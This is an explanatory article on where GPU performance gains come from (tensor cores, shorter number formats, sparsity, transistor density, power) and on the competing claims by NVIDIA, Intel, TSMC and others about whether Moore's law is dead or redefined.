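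The combined series is the better guide for someone buying GPUs to run AI models. Separating the series helps show what redesign contributed, though Epoch AI's separation is incomplete because it lists the same 2,200 TFLOPS for the B200 in both. When it introduced its database, Epoch AI put the growth in raw operations at around 20% a year, before counting tensor cores and shorter numbers. That is a doubling every 3.8 years, close to the pace of density growth.

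### Tensor cores and complex instructions

A basic GPU instruction multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The chip first has to fetch the instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, put this overhead at 30 picojoules on an old 45 nm process, compared with 1.5 picojoules for the arithmetic.

A tensor core does much more work per instruction. The first version multiplied two 4×4 matrices and added the product to a third. Each of the 16 results takes four multiplications and four additions, so the core performs 128 operations for the overhead of one instruction.

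| Instruction | Operations | Arithmetic (pJ) | Overhead (pJ) | Total per operation (pJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply and add | 2 | 1.5 | 30 | 15.8 |
| Four-number dot product | 8 | 6 | 30 | 4.5 |
| 4×4 matrix multiplication | 128 | 110 | 30 | 1.1 |

Energy per operation falls 14-fold, even though the arithmetic itself takes no less energy. According to *NVIDIA Tensor Core Evolution* (Patel and Chen, 2025), NVIDIA added tensor cores to the V100 only a few months before finalising the design.

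Later tensor cores multiply larger matrices, which also reduces the data moved per multiplication. Multiplying two n×n matrices takes n³ multiplications but only 2n² input numbers, so doubling n doubles how many times the chip uses each number it loads.

Comparing Epoch AI's performance figures with transistor counts shows when these changes paid off:

| GPU | Year | Peak 16-bit TFLOPS | Transistors (billions) | TFLOPS per billion transistors |
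|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 21 | 15.3 | 1.4 |
| V100 | 2017 | 120 | 21.1 | 5.7 |
| A100 | 2020 | 310 | 54.2 | 5.7 |
| H100 | 2022 | 990 | 80 | 12.4 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,200 | 208 | 10.6 |

Performance per transistor jumped in 2017 and again in 2022, but otherwise stayed level or fell. From the V100, which introduced tensor cores, to the B200, 16-bit performance doubled 4.2 times and transistor count doubled 3.3 times. The increase in transistor count therefore accounted for almost four fifths of the doublings in 16-bit performance.

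### Shorter numbers

To multiply two numbers, a circuit combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, as in long multiplication. Two 32-bit integers require 1,024 combinations, while two 8-bit integers require 64. In Dally's figures, going from 32 to 8 bits cuts the energy per multiplication from 3.1 to 0.2 picojoules and shrinks the circuit about 12-fold. The energy needed to move numbers falls only in proportion to their length. On NVIDIA's specification sheets, halving the number of bits usually doubles peak performance.

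The drawback is rounding error, because four bits can represent only 16 values. Suppose most of a model's weights lie between −0.2 and 0.2, but a few reach −0.8 or 0.8. Sixteen values spread evenly over the whole range are 0.107 apart. If the designer limits the outliers to ±0.2, the values are 0.027 apart, so most weights have a quarter of the rounding error and only the outliers have more.

NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, also gives every group of 16 numbers its own 8-bit scale factor, so each group can use a range that suits it. Each number therefore takes 4 + 8/16 = 4.5 bits. Dally (2026) said in a lecture at the National University of Singapore, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, that careful clipping makes four bits almost as good as six.

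### Structured sparsity

Many weights in a trained network are close to zero. Developers can set them to exactly zero, retrain the remaining weights to compensate, and skip the multiplications by zero. But if the zeros are scattered, the hardware loses time finding them. For this reason, NVIDIA's tensor cores have since 2020 supported a fixed pattern in which two of every four weights must be zero.

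For example, a developer might change the weights 0.9, 0.02, −0.01 and 0.5 to 0.9, 0, 0 and 0.5. The chip stores only 0.9 and 0.5, along with their positions, which it uses to select the matching inputs. It then does two multiplications instead of four, which doubles its theoretical peak performance.

In practice, Patel and Chen report, complete matrix multiplications on the H100 speed up by far less than a factor of two, partly because of power limits and poorly optimised software. Forcing weights into the pattern can also make a model less accurate. Most AI laboratories ignore the feature when running their models, and Patel and Chen urge NVIDIA to stop advertising performance figures that depend on it.

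Rubin may make sparsity more useful. NVIDIA says the chip can apply the same pattern to attention scores, which are intermediate results it calculates while a model runs. Developers would then not have to prune and retrain the weights.

### Huang's law

According to Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, *IEEE Spectrum* coined the term "Huang's law", after NVIDIA's Jensen Huang. Huang's law holds that GPU performance on AI work grows much faster than Moore's law. In 2024 NVIDIA presented a version in which performance rose 1,000-fold in eight years, from 19 TFLOPS for the P100 to 20,000 for the B200.

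The P100 figure is for 16-bit numbers, and the B200 figure is for 4-bit numbers with sparsity. Going from 16 bits to 4 multiplies the peak by four, and sparsity doubles it again. Removing both gives:

20,000 / (4 × 2) = 2,500 TFLOPS, and 2,500 / 19 = 132

(The 2,500 is slightly more than Epoch AI's 2,200 for the B200, probably because NVIDIA used a faster version of the chip.) On a like-for-like basis, then, performance rose 132-fold. The transistor figures allow a fuller breakdown, again assuming 830 mm² for each Blackwell die:

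| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| More silicon | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 16-bit performance per transistor | 9.7 | 3.3 |
| 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | 4 | 2.0 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 1.0 |
| Total | about 1,050 | 10.0 |

Density supplied less than a quarter of the doublings. Three of the ten come from changing the kind of operation that counts.

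Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the calculation uses only five GPUs and mixes levels of precision. They consider it especially misleading as a forecast, because the number of bits cannot keep falling. The 1,000-fold gain implies growth of 138% a year, compared with 73% for the fastest trend in their own data.

There is still a good case for counting lower precision in a record of past progress, because neural networks tolerate it very well, particularly when answering users rather than training. If a model gives equally good answers with 4-bit numbers, its owner gets four times the peak performance. The case for counting sparsity is much weaker, since few laboratories use it. Without sparsity, the gain falls to about 530-fold, or a doubling every 0.9 years. At a constant 16 bits, performance doubled every 1.1 years. Both rates are far above Moore's law, but they are also faster than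 the long-run trend because the period measured begins just before tensor cores arrived.

Huang's law does not describe performance on 64-bit numbers, which scientific computing often needs. The 64-bit performance of NVIDIA's leading GPUs peaked with the H100 in 2022. By 2025, AMD's best datacenter GPU was 63 times as fast as NVIDIA's B300 at 64-bit arithmetic.

### Dally's breakdown

In 2023 Dally broke down another 1,000-fold gain, from the K20X of 2012 to the H100. The K20X performed about 4 trillion 32-bit operations a second, and the H100 performs 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second with sparsity.

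| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process, 28 nm to 5 nm | 2.5 |
| Sparsity | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 |

The Next Platform also attributes a factor of 2.5 to manufacturing, including higher clock speeds, but splits the rest into 4 for precision and 100 for architecture. Its precision factor is 4 because numbers shrank from 32 bits to 8. Dally's factor of 16 reflects the energy needed to multiply numbers, which scales with the square of their length.

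Dally's factor of 2.5 for manufacturing measures performance per watt, as he explained in his 2026 lecture, so it can be smaller than the rise in density. From GK110, the chip in the K20X, to GH100, density grew 7.8-fold, from 12.6 to 98.3 MTr/mm². Dally also said in the lecture that the spacing of the wires had shrunk by slightly less than a factor of 3 between 28 nm and 4 nm. Shrinking the spacing by a factor of 2.8 in both dimensions would raise density 7.8-fold, so his figures are consistent with the density data.

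The difference between 7.8 and 2.5 comes from the end of Dennard scaling. If an area holds 7.8 times as many transistors, but the chip does only 2.5 times as much work per unit of energy, then running them all at the old speed takes:

7.8 / 2.5 = 3.1 times as much power per square millimetre

Dally's figure is therefore a fair estimate of how much faster an old design would run on the new process at the same power, but it understates how much the H100 depends on density. At GK110's density, the H100's 80 billion transistors would cover about 6,300 mm², more than seven dies at the reticle limit. NVIDIA could not have fitted so many tensor cores on one die without the denser process, so the contributions of design and manufacturing are not really independent.

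The four factors also account for the entire performance gain without counting the increase in power. A plug-in card like the K20X can draw at most about 300 watts, while the H100 draws 700. Performance per watt therefore rose at most about 430-fold, less than the product of the four factors, so they cannot all be accurate as efficiency gains. Dally's slides mark them as approximate.

In his 2026 lecture, Dally extended the comparison to Blackwell, which gave a 5,000-fold gain in twelve years. He attributed a factor of 32 to shorter numbers, 3 to manufacturing, 2 to sparsity and 2 to the second die. That leaves about 13 for complex instructions, almost the same as in 2023.

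### The cost in power

The fastest datacenter GPU drew 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 in 2025, a 6.4-fold increase. These are the power levels the cooling is designed for, and short peaks can be higher. Power has grown much more slowly across all datacenter GPUs, doubling about every 15 years, because 60 of the 102 GPUs in the MIT study draw between 200 and 300 watts.

Over the same 18 years, 16-bit performance rose about 6,500-fold, so performance per watt rose roughly 1,000-fold, doubling every 1.8 years. Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* found a doubling time of two years for leading AI chips. Epoch AI's earlier study, *Trends in machine learning hardware*, found a doubling time of three years for GPUs used in machine learning.

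Recent progress at a fixed precision is closer to the slower estimate. The H100 delivers about 1.4 TFLOPS per watt at 16 bits and the B200 about 2.2. That is a 1.6-fold gain in two years, or a doubling about every three years.

NVIDIA promises that Rubin will do up to ten times as much work per unit of energy as Blackwell when running AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Its description of the chip doesn't include a power figure for a single GPU. The promised gain also depends on memory, networking and software, so it can't be compared with these figures for arithmetic.

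### Which gains NVIDIA can repeat

Complex instructions can make GPUs only slightly more efficient by reducing overhead further. Dally puts this overhead at about 11% in current GPUs, so eliminating it would make them 1.12 times as efficient (1 / 0.89).

Shorter numbers could raise performance further, but each step is harder. Going from 4 bits to 2 would double peak performance again, if models stayed accurate. The Next Platform quotes Dally as saying that accuracy drops "precipitously" when designers simply switch from 8 bits to 4, so NVIDIA needed its clipping and scaling methods. Dally still expects to go well below 4 bits, and even below one bit per number on average with compression.

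NVIDIA can also give more of the chip to the operations that AI uses most. The B300 is 3.1 times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, instead of the usual two times, while its 64-bit performance is very low. NVIDIA can reuse the space from the 64-bit circuits only once. It can keep adding silicon, but that uses more power and costs more money.

Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that performance will keep growing at its past rate, because reduced precision and multiple dies are short-term solutions. Dally is more optimistic, although he too sees "diminishing returns from semiconductor scaling itself", as quoted in NUS School of Computing's *NUS hosts NVIDIA Chief Scientist William Dally for Distinguished Speakers Series* (2026).

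Rubin's specifications support Dally's optimism for at least one more generation. NVIDIA lists its peak 4-bit performance as 50,000 TFLOPS, which is 2.5 times Blackwell's figure with sparsity and 5 times its figure without. The fairer comparison depends on how much the 50,000 figure relies on Rubin's new form of sparsity. By either comparison, performance grew faster than the number of transistors, which rose 1.6-fold. Rubin did not gain this performance from a shorter number format, but NVIDIA did double the amount of data each tensor core processes per clock cycle. Memory bandwidth rose 2.8-fold, to 22 TB/s, much faster than its long-run trend.

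Another 1,000-fold gain in eight years would be much harder. At the pace TSMC currently plans, density would rise only about 1.7-fold in that time, so a factor of almost 600 would have to come from more silicon, more power and better design.

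## Is Moore's law dead, slowing or redefined?

Executives who call Moore's law dead and those who call it alive are mostly talking about different quantities. NVIDIA has usually meant cost or performance, TSMC has meant density, and Intel has often meant the number of transistors in a package. Hardly anyone still claims that density doubles every two years. Each company also favours the definition that suits what it sells, which is a reason to check its arguments against actual chips, though they may still be right.

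### NVIDIA's case that the law is dead

Jensen Huang had been calling Moore's law dead for nine years when NVIDIA announced his resignation as chief executive in November 2026. Thubron reports in *Nvidia boss* that Huang said so at a conference in Beijing in September 2017 and claimed to be the first head of a major chip company to say it. He also predicted that GPUs would soon replace central processors, which were Intel's main business. Intel disagreed. If Huang meant density, his claim fit NVIDIA's new datacenter chip, GV100, which was only 3% denser than its predecessor. But density in that line nearly quadrupled over the next five years.

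Huang's best-known statement came in September 2022, when a journalist asked about the prices of NVIDIA's new gaming cards. PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO proclaims 'Moore's law is dead' over RTX 40-series GPU pricing* quotes him as replying "Moore's law is dead" and saying that its ability to deliver "twice the performance at the same cost" every year and a half was "completely over". His claim was about performance and cost, not transistor density, and the 18-month period comes from David House rather than Moore.

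The prices had certainly gone up. Video Games Chronicle's *Declining GPU prices are a thing 'of the past', says Nvidia CEO* put the RTX 4090 at 7% above the 2020 launch price of the RTX 3090, and the RTX 4080 at 29% above the RTX 3080. The 29% applies to the cheaper of two RTX 4080 models. The other cost 72% more than the RTX 3080. Dividing launch prices by transistor counts gives a mixed picture:

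| Card | Year | Launch price | Chip | Transistors (billions) | Price per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 2020 | about $1,500 | GA102 | 28.3 | $53 |
| RTX 4090 | 2022 | $1,599 | AD102 | 76.3 | $21 |
| RTX 3080 | 2020 | $699 | GA102 | 28.3 | $25 |
| RTX 4080 (16 GB) | 2022 | $1,199 | AD103 | 45.9 | $26 |

Buyers of the most expensive card got 2.5 times as many transistors per dollar as two years earlier, a faster increase than Moore's law predicts, while buyers of the RTX 4080 got slightly fewer per dollar than two years earlier. TSMC made both new chips on the same process, so the difference mostly reflects how NVIDIA priced its cards. Transistor density rose 2.8-fold from GA102 to AD102, in the generation whose prices Huang was defending.

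Huang also said that a wafer had become "a lot more expensive". PC Gamer notes that NVIDIA had just switched from Samsung to TSMC, so it was paying for a more advanced process as well as any general rise in prices. With equal yields, transistors would have become more expensive only if a TSMC wafer cost more than 2.8 times as much as a Samsung one. If the TSMC wafer cost the estimated $16,000, the Samsung wafer would have had to cost less than $5,800.

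NVIDIA's own claims for the RTX 4090 come close to the pace Huang had declared over, a doubling every year and a half, or a 2.5-fold gain in two years. NVIDIA said the card ran Microsoft Flight Simulator two to four times as fast as its predecessor, which is 1.9 to 3.7 times as fast per dollar after the price increase. That is a manufacturer's figure for a single game, and better software may account for some of the gain. Huang probably would not have credited such gains to Moore's law anyway, because he called computing "a software and chip problem", as quoted in Slashdot's *'Moore's Law Is Dead,' Says Nvidia CEO*.

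The cost argument was premature in 2022 but has since become stronger, because estimated wafer prices for N2 and A16 are rising faster than density. Hutcheson stopped defending the law for the same reason.

NVIDIA has since put more weight on system design. Soon after a supercomputing conference in November 2025, Harris wrote in *3 Ways NVIDIA Is Powering the Industrial Revolution* that "Moore's Law has run its course, and parallel processing is the way forward." As evidence, the NVIDIA blog post compares the five most energy-efficient supercomputers, all of which use NVIDIA GPUs, with the best machines that use only central processors. The GPU machines average 70.1 billion operations per second per watt and the others 15.5. This comparison can't show whether transistors are still improving, because it covers two designs at one moment, though the 4.5-fold advantage is a good reason to buy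 GPUs. GPUs also benefit from denser transistors.

Huang discussed Moore's law again in Berlin in October 2026. The Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻 (National Business Daily) paraphrased him as saying that it had basically reached its end, so chips, systems, software and algorithms had to be designed together. At the same event, NVIDIA launched DSX POD, which it markets as an "AI factory". NVIDIA sells whole systems, so it benefits if customers believe that better chips are no longer enough.

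### Intel's retreat to three years

Pat Gelsinger, who became Intel's chief executive in 2021, at first insisted that the law was "alive and well". He even said that Intel could beat its pace until at least 2031, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's CEO says Moore's Law is slowing to a three-year cadence*. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2022, Intel announced that new ways of combining dies would "propel Moore's Law forward for years to come". Gelsinger's aspiration was to go from 100 billion transistors in a package to a trillion by 2030:

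8 × 0.693 / ln(10) = 2.4 years

So Intel's stated goal implied slower growth than Moore's law, which Gelsinger expected Intel to beat. Doubling every two years would have given 1.6 trillion transistors. The goal also depended on the size of the product, since Cerebras had already put 1.2 trillion transistors on a wafer-sized chip in 2019.

In March 2023 Gelsinger told an audience at MIT that "we're probably doubling effectively closer to every three years now". MIT News' *A glimpse inside Intel* described the talk as optimistic and quoted him as saying the industry still had "about a decade" ahead of it. Sims's *Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger says Moore's Law isn't dead* reports that his concession about the slower pace made headlines only months later, after MIT posted a video.

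Gelsinger didn't say exactly what was doubling. Tom's Hardware thinks he meant manufacturing processes. If so, he was about right for the recent past, since transistor density in NVIDIA's datacenter line has doubled every three to three and a half years. But he was too optimistic about the years ahead, because TSMC's plans imply that density will take ten or eleven years to double. If he meant transistors per package, he was too pessimistic, because NVIDIA has doubled that number every 2.2 years.

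Gelsinger also said that the economics had shifted, because a factory that cost about $10 billion seven or eight years earlier now cost about $20 billion. But if transistor density doubles every three years, a factory that processes the same number of wafers makes 5.7 times as many transistors after seven and a half years. The factory cost per transistor would fall by almost two thirds, even though the factory costs twice as much. These figures don't show that transistors had stopped getting cheaper, although later estimates for N2 suggest that they have.

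Intel had good reasons to sound confident, as it was building factories in Arizona and Ohio and the United States had just set aside $52 billion to support domestic chip making and research. AMD, which competes with both Intel and NVIDIA, took a similar position. TechSpot reports that AMD's chief technology officer, Mark Papermaster, disputed Huang's 2022 claim shortly after NVIDIA's price increases. AMD held that the law had slowed but not ended.

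### TSMC's two answers

In August 2019, Godfrey Cheng, who had recently joined TSMC, wrote in the company's blog post *Moore's Law is not Dead*, "Moore's Law is about density!" He blamed much of the confusion on people who expect performance to double. Cheng argued that density matters because a chip's cost is proportional to its area. This is a reasonable approximation within one process, if yield is ignored, but not between processes, because wafer prices differ.

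Cheng gave no rate, so any increase in density would prove him right. Peak logic density did rise after 2018, about 2.6-fold from N7 to N2, but that is a doubling only every five years. He first defined density as the number of transistors in a two-dimensional area, but later in the same post he also counted "system level density", which TSMC can increase by packaging memory closer to the processor. That can make a computer much faster without increasing the transistor density of either chip.

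TSMC's Kevin Zhang later gave a different answer. Zuhair's *TSMC Doesn't Care if Moore's Law is Alive or Dead* quotes his reply to the analyst Ian Cutress: "my simple answer is - I don't care." Zhang cared that technology kept scaling. He then objected that people define the law too narrowly, as two-dimensional shrinking, and concluded that "Moore's Law, or technology scaling, will continue". This equates the law with technology scaling, so the law can continue without its two-year rate.

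Zhang cited a 30% improvement in energy efficiency from 5 nm to 3 nm when asked whether TSMC's new processes were incremental. That improvement is useful to customers, especially those with large datacenters, but it is hardly evidence of a doubling. TSMC sells both denser processes and advanced packaging, so it gains from a definition of Moore's law that includes both.

### Peddie's shader count

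Jon Peddie runs a market research firm that covers the graphics industry. In September 2025 he wrote that Moore's law "is not dead". Peddie (2025), in *The Evolution of Shaders*, bases the argument on the number of shaders, the small arithmetic units that do most of a GPU's work. High-end gaming GPUs went from 128 shaders in 2007 to 21,760 in 2025, a 170-fold increase that Peddie says "far exceeds Moore's Law". It is actually slower:

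18 × 0.693 / ln(170) = 2.4 years

Doubling every two years would have produced a 512-fold increase, or about 65,500 shaders.

Even a faster rise would not have settled the question, because shader counts don't measure density. A designer can also add shaders by making the die larger or by using fewer transistors for each shader. From G80, the 128-shader chip, to GB202, the contributions were roughly:

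87 (density) × 1.56 (die area) × 1.25 (shaders per transistor) = 170

Peddie is right that density kept rising, and it supplied most of the growth in transistor counts. But by his figures, density doubled only about every three years between NVIDIA's NV20 of 2001, which had 57 million transistors on 128 mm², and the Blackwell gaming chip, which has 92 billion on 750 mm².

Peddie makes a better case with prices. A high-end card cost up to $800 in 2007 and $1,900 in 2025, by his figures, so the number of shaders per dollar rose about 72-fold. That is a doubling every 2.9 years, before adjusting for inflation, and each shader also became faster.

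Progress has stalled recently, however, which the long-term average does not show. At launch prices, the RTX 4090 offered 10.2 shaders per dollar in 2022, and the RTX 5090 offered 11.5 in 2025, only 12% more. NVIDIA made both on the same process, so transistor density could not contribute to the gain. On cost, the years since 2022 fit Huang's description better than Peddie's.

### Three replacement measures

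Some engineers and executives would rather measure progress by something other than density on a flat die. In March 2024 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, and its chief scientist, H.-S. Philip Wong, used two such measures. Liu and Wong (2024), in *How We'll Reach a 1 Trillion Transistor GPU*, counted the transistors in a GPU made of several dies and also tracked "energy-efficient performance". NVIDIA prefers the performance of a complete system. Each can be turned into a forecast that could fail:

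| Measure | Forecast | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per package | A GPU with more than a trillion transistors by 2034 | No such GPU by 2034 |
| Energy-efficient performance | Threefold gain every two years | Slower growth over several generations, measured the same way |
| System performance | AI performance doubles every year | Slower growth at the same precision, cost and power |

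The trillion-transistor forecast, which PC Gamer quotes, is easy to meet. Blackwell already had 208 billion transistors in 2024:

10 × 0.693 / ln(1,000 / 208) = 4.4 years

The forecast of a trillion-transistor GPU would come true even if transistor counts grew at less than half the pace of Moore's law. If the count keeps doubling every 2.2 years, a GPU will pass a trillion transistors around 2030. Doubling every two years would be a stricter test, and NVIDIA has narrowly missed that pace since 2016, even with a second die.

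Energy-efficient performance combines the energy that an operation takes with the time it takes:

energy-efficient performance = 1 / (energy × time)

A new circuit that uses half the energy and takes two thirds of the time gives 1 / (1/2 × 2/3), a threefold gain. Liu and Wong wrote that this measure was "on track to triple every two years", and they expected advanced packaging to make this possible.

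Energy-efficient performance multiplies two improvements, in the energy and the time of a switching operation, so its threefold gain isn't directly comparable to Moore's doubling. Dennard scaling would have raised it even faster, by 3.8-fold per generation from smaller transistors alone. The typical shrink of 1.4 cuts the energy of one switching operation by a factor of 1.4³ and its time by 1.4, for a combined gain of 1.4⁴.

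The result also depends heavily on how "time" is defined. NVIDIA's fastest datacenter GPU did roughly 1,000 times as many operations per unit of energy in 2025 as in 2007. Tripling every two years over those 18 years would require a gain of about 19,700 in energy efficiency multiplied by speed. If "time" means the duration of one basic operation, each operation would have had to become 20 times faster, and clock speeds have risen far less than that, so the GPUs fall well short of the forecast. If it means the time the whole chip needs for a fixed amount of arithmetic, performance rose 6,500-fold, and the total gain of about 6.5 million easily beats the forecast. Liu and Wong's unit, the inverse of a femtojoule-picosecond, suggests that the measure applies to small circuits rather than whole GPUs, but a fair test would need a fixed circuit and task.

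System performance is closest to what customers want. At the CES trade show in January 2026, Huang called Rubin a "gigantic step up in performance" although it had only 1.6 times as many transistors as its predecessor, according to Business Chief's *Jensen Huang's CES Spotlight*. Dally had earlier called Huang's law "the metric that matters" in a keynote covered in Merritt's *NVIDIA Chief Scientist Highlights New AI Research in GTC Keynote*. TSMC has also shifted its emphasis toward systems. Its executive April Li said in August 2026 that integrated computing systems would drive the next phase of AI growth, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI growth to hinge on integrated systems* (2026).

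The annual doubling in Merritt's version of Huang's law has already failed one strict test, because 16-bit performance doubled only every 1.7 years from the H100 to the B200, even though power also rose. Annual doubling is much easier to achieve when whole systems are compared, since a system has no fixed size. NVIDIA sells Rubin in racks of 72 GPUs and can link the racks into groups of more than 1,000 GPUs. Moving from one rack to such a group could raise performance up to 14-fold without any technical progress, but the price would rise correspondingly.

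A one-time change in the type of chip can also be mistaken for a trend. Harris reports that 8,192 H100s scored more than twice as high as about 150,000 central processors on a test of searching large networks of data. That is at least 36 times as much work per chip, but a customer can switch from central processors to GPUs only once.

Many people nevertheless care most about performance. Fortune (2024) wrote that, strictly speaking, Moore's law was "no longer valid", and then asked "But so what?", because computing was still advancing at a "scorching pace". This is a sensible position for computer buyers, to whom the source of improvements matters less than whether they continue. But anyone trying to predict whether they will continue also needs to know where they come from.

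### Can Moore's law fail?

If people can replace the measure whenever the old one falls behind, Moore's law can never be wrong. This objection to redefining the law has some merit. For NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs, doubling times range from 3.3 years for density to 1.4 years for peak performance, so anyone who chooses a measure after seeing the results can find one that doubles in close to Moore's two years or faster. imec's measure, the area of a logic cell, is another option.

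Moore himself revised the law in 1975, and defenders of redefining it can cite that as a precedent. However, he changed only the rate, not what he was counting, and he did so before the slowdown. His new forecast could have failed, but it held for Intel's processors for more than thirty years. Most of the recent proposals change the quantity being counted, and they came after growth in the old one had slowed.

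Intel's 2015 revision was closer to Moore's own revision. Krzanich changed only the interval between processes and gave a date for the next process, but Intel missed that date by two years. A revised version of the law can therefore still be proved wrong, as long as whoever revises it says what will grow, how fast and by when.

Carver Mead, the engineer who coined the term "Moore's law", saw it more as a cause of the trend than as a forecast. Hutcheson quotes him as saying that it is "really about people's belief in the future" and their willingness to work towards it. That belief helps explain why the trend lasted so long, since manufacturers and their suppliers invested on the assumption that it would. But no transistor count could refute a statement about belief, so Mead's view doesn't help determine whether the law still holds.

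Hutcheson's replacement for the law has a similar weakness. With the cost version dead, he proposes that scaling and new materials now serve to increase the value of chips. If value is measured by what customers pay, a higher price counts as success, yet Huang used higher prices as evidence that the law was over. Hutcheson's definition therefore needs an independent measure of value, such as the work a chip does per dollar.

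A claim that the law is dead can be just as hard to refute. Gelsinger remarked in 2023 that people had been declaring it dead for three or four decades. Between Huang's statements in Beijing and Berlin, the density of NVIDIA's datacenter chips rose nearly eightfold. That contradicts him if "dead" means that density has stopped growing, but not if by Moore's law he meant a doubling every two years, which would have required a 23-fold increase, or falling costs.
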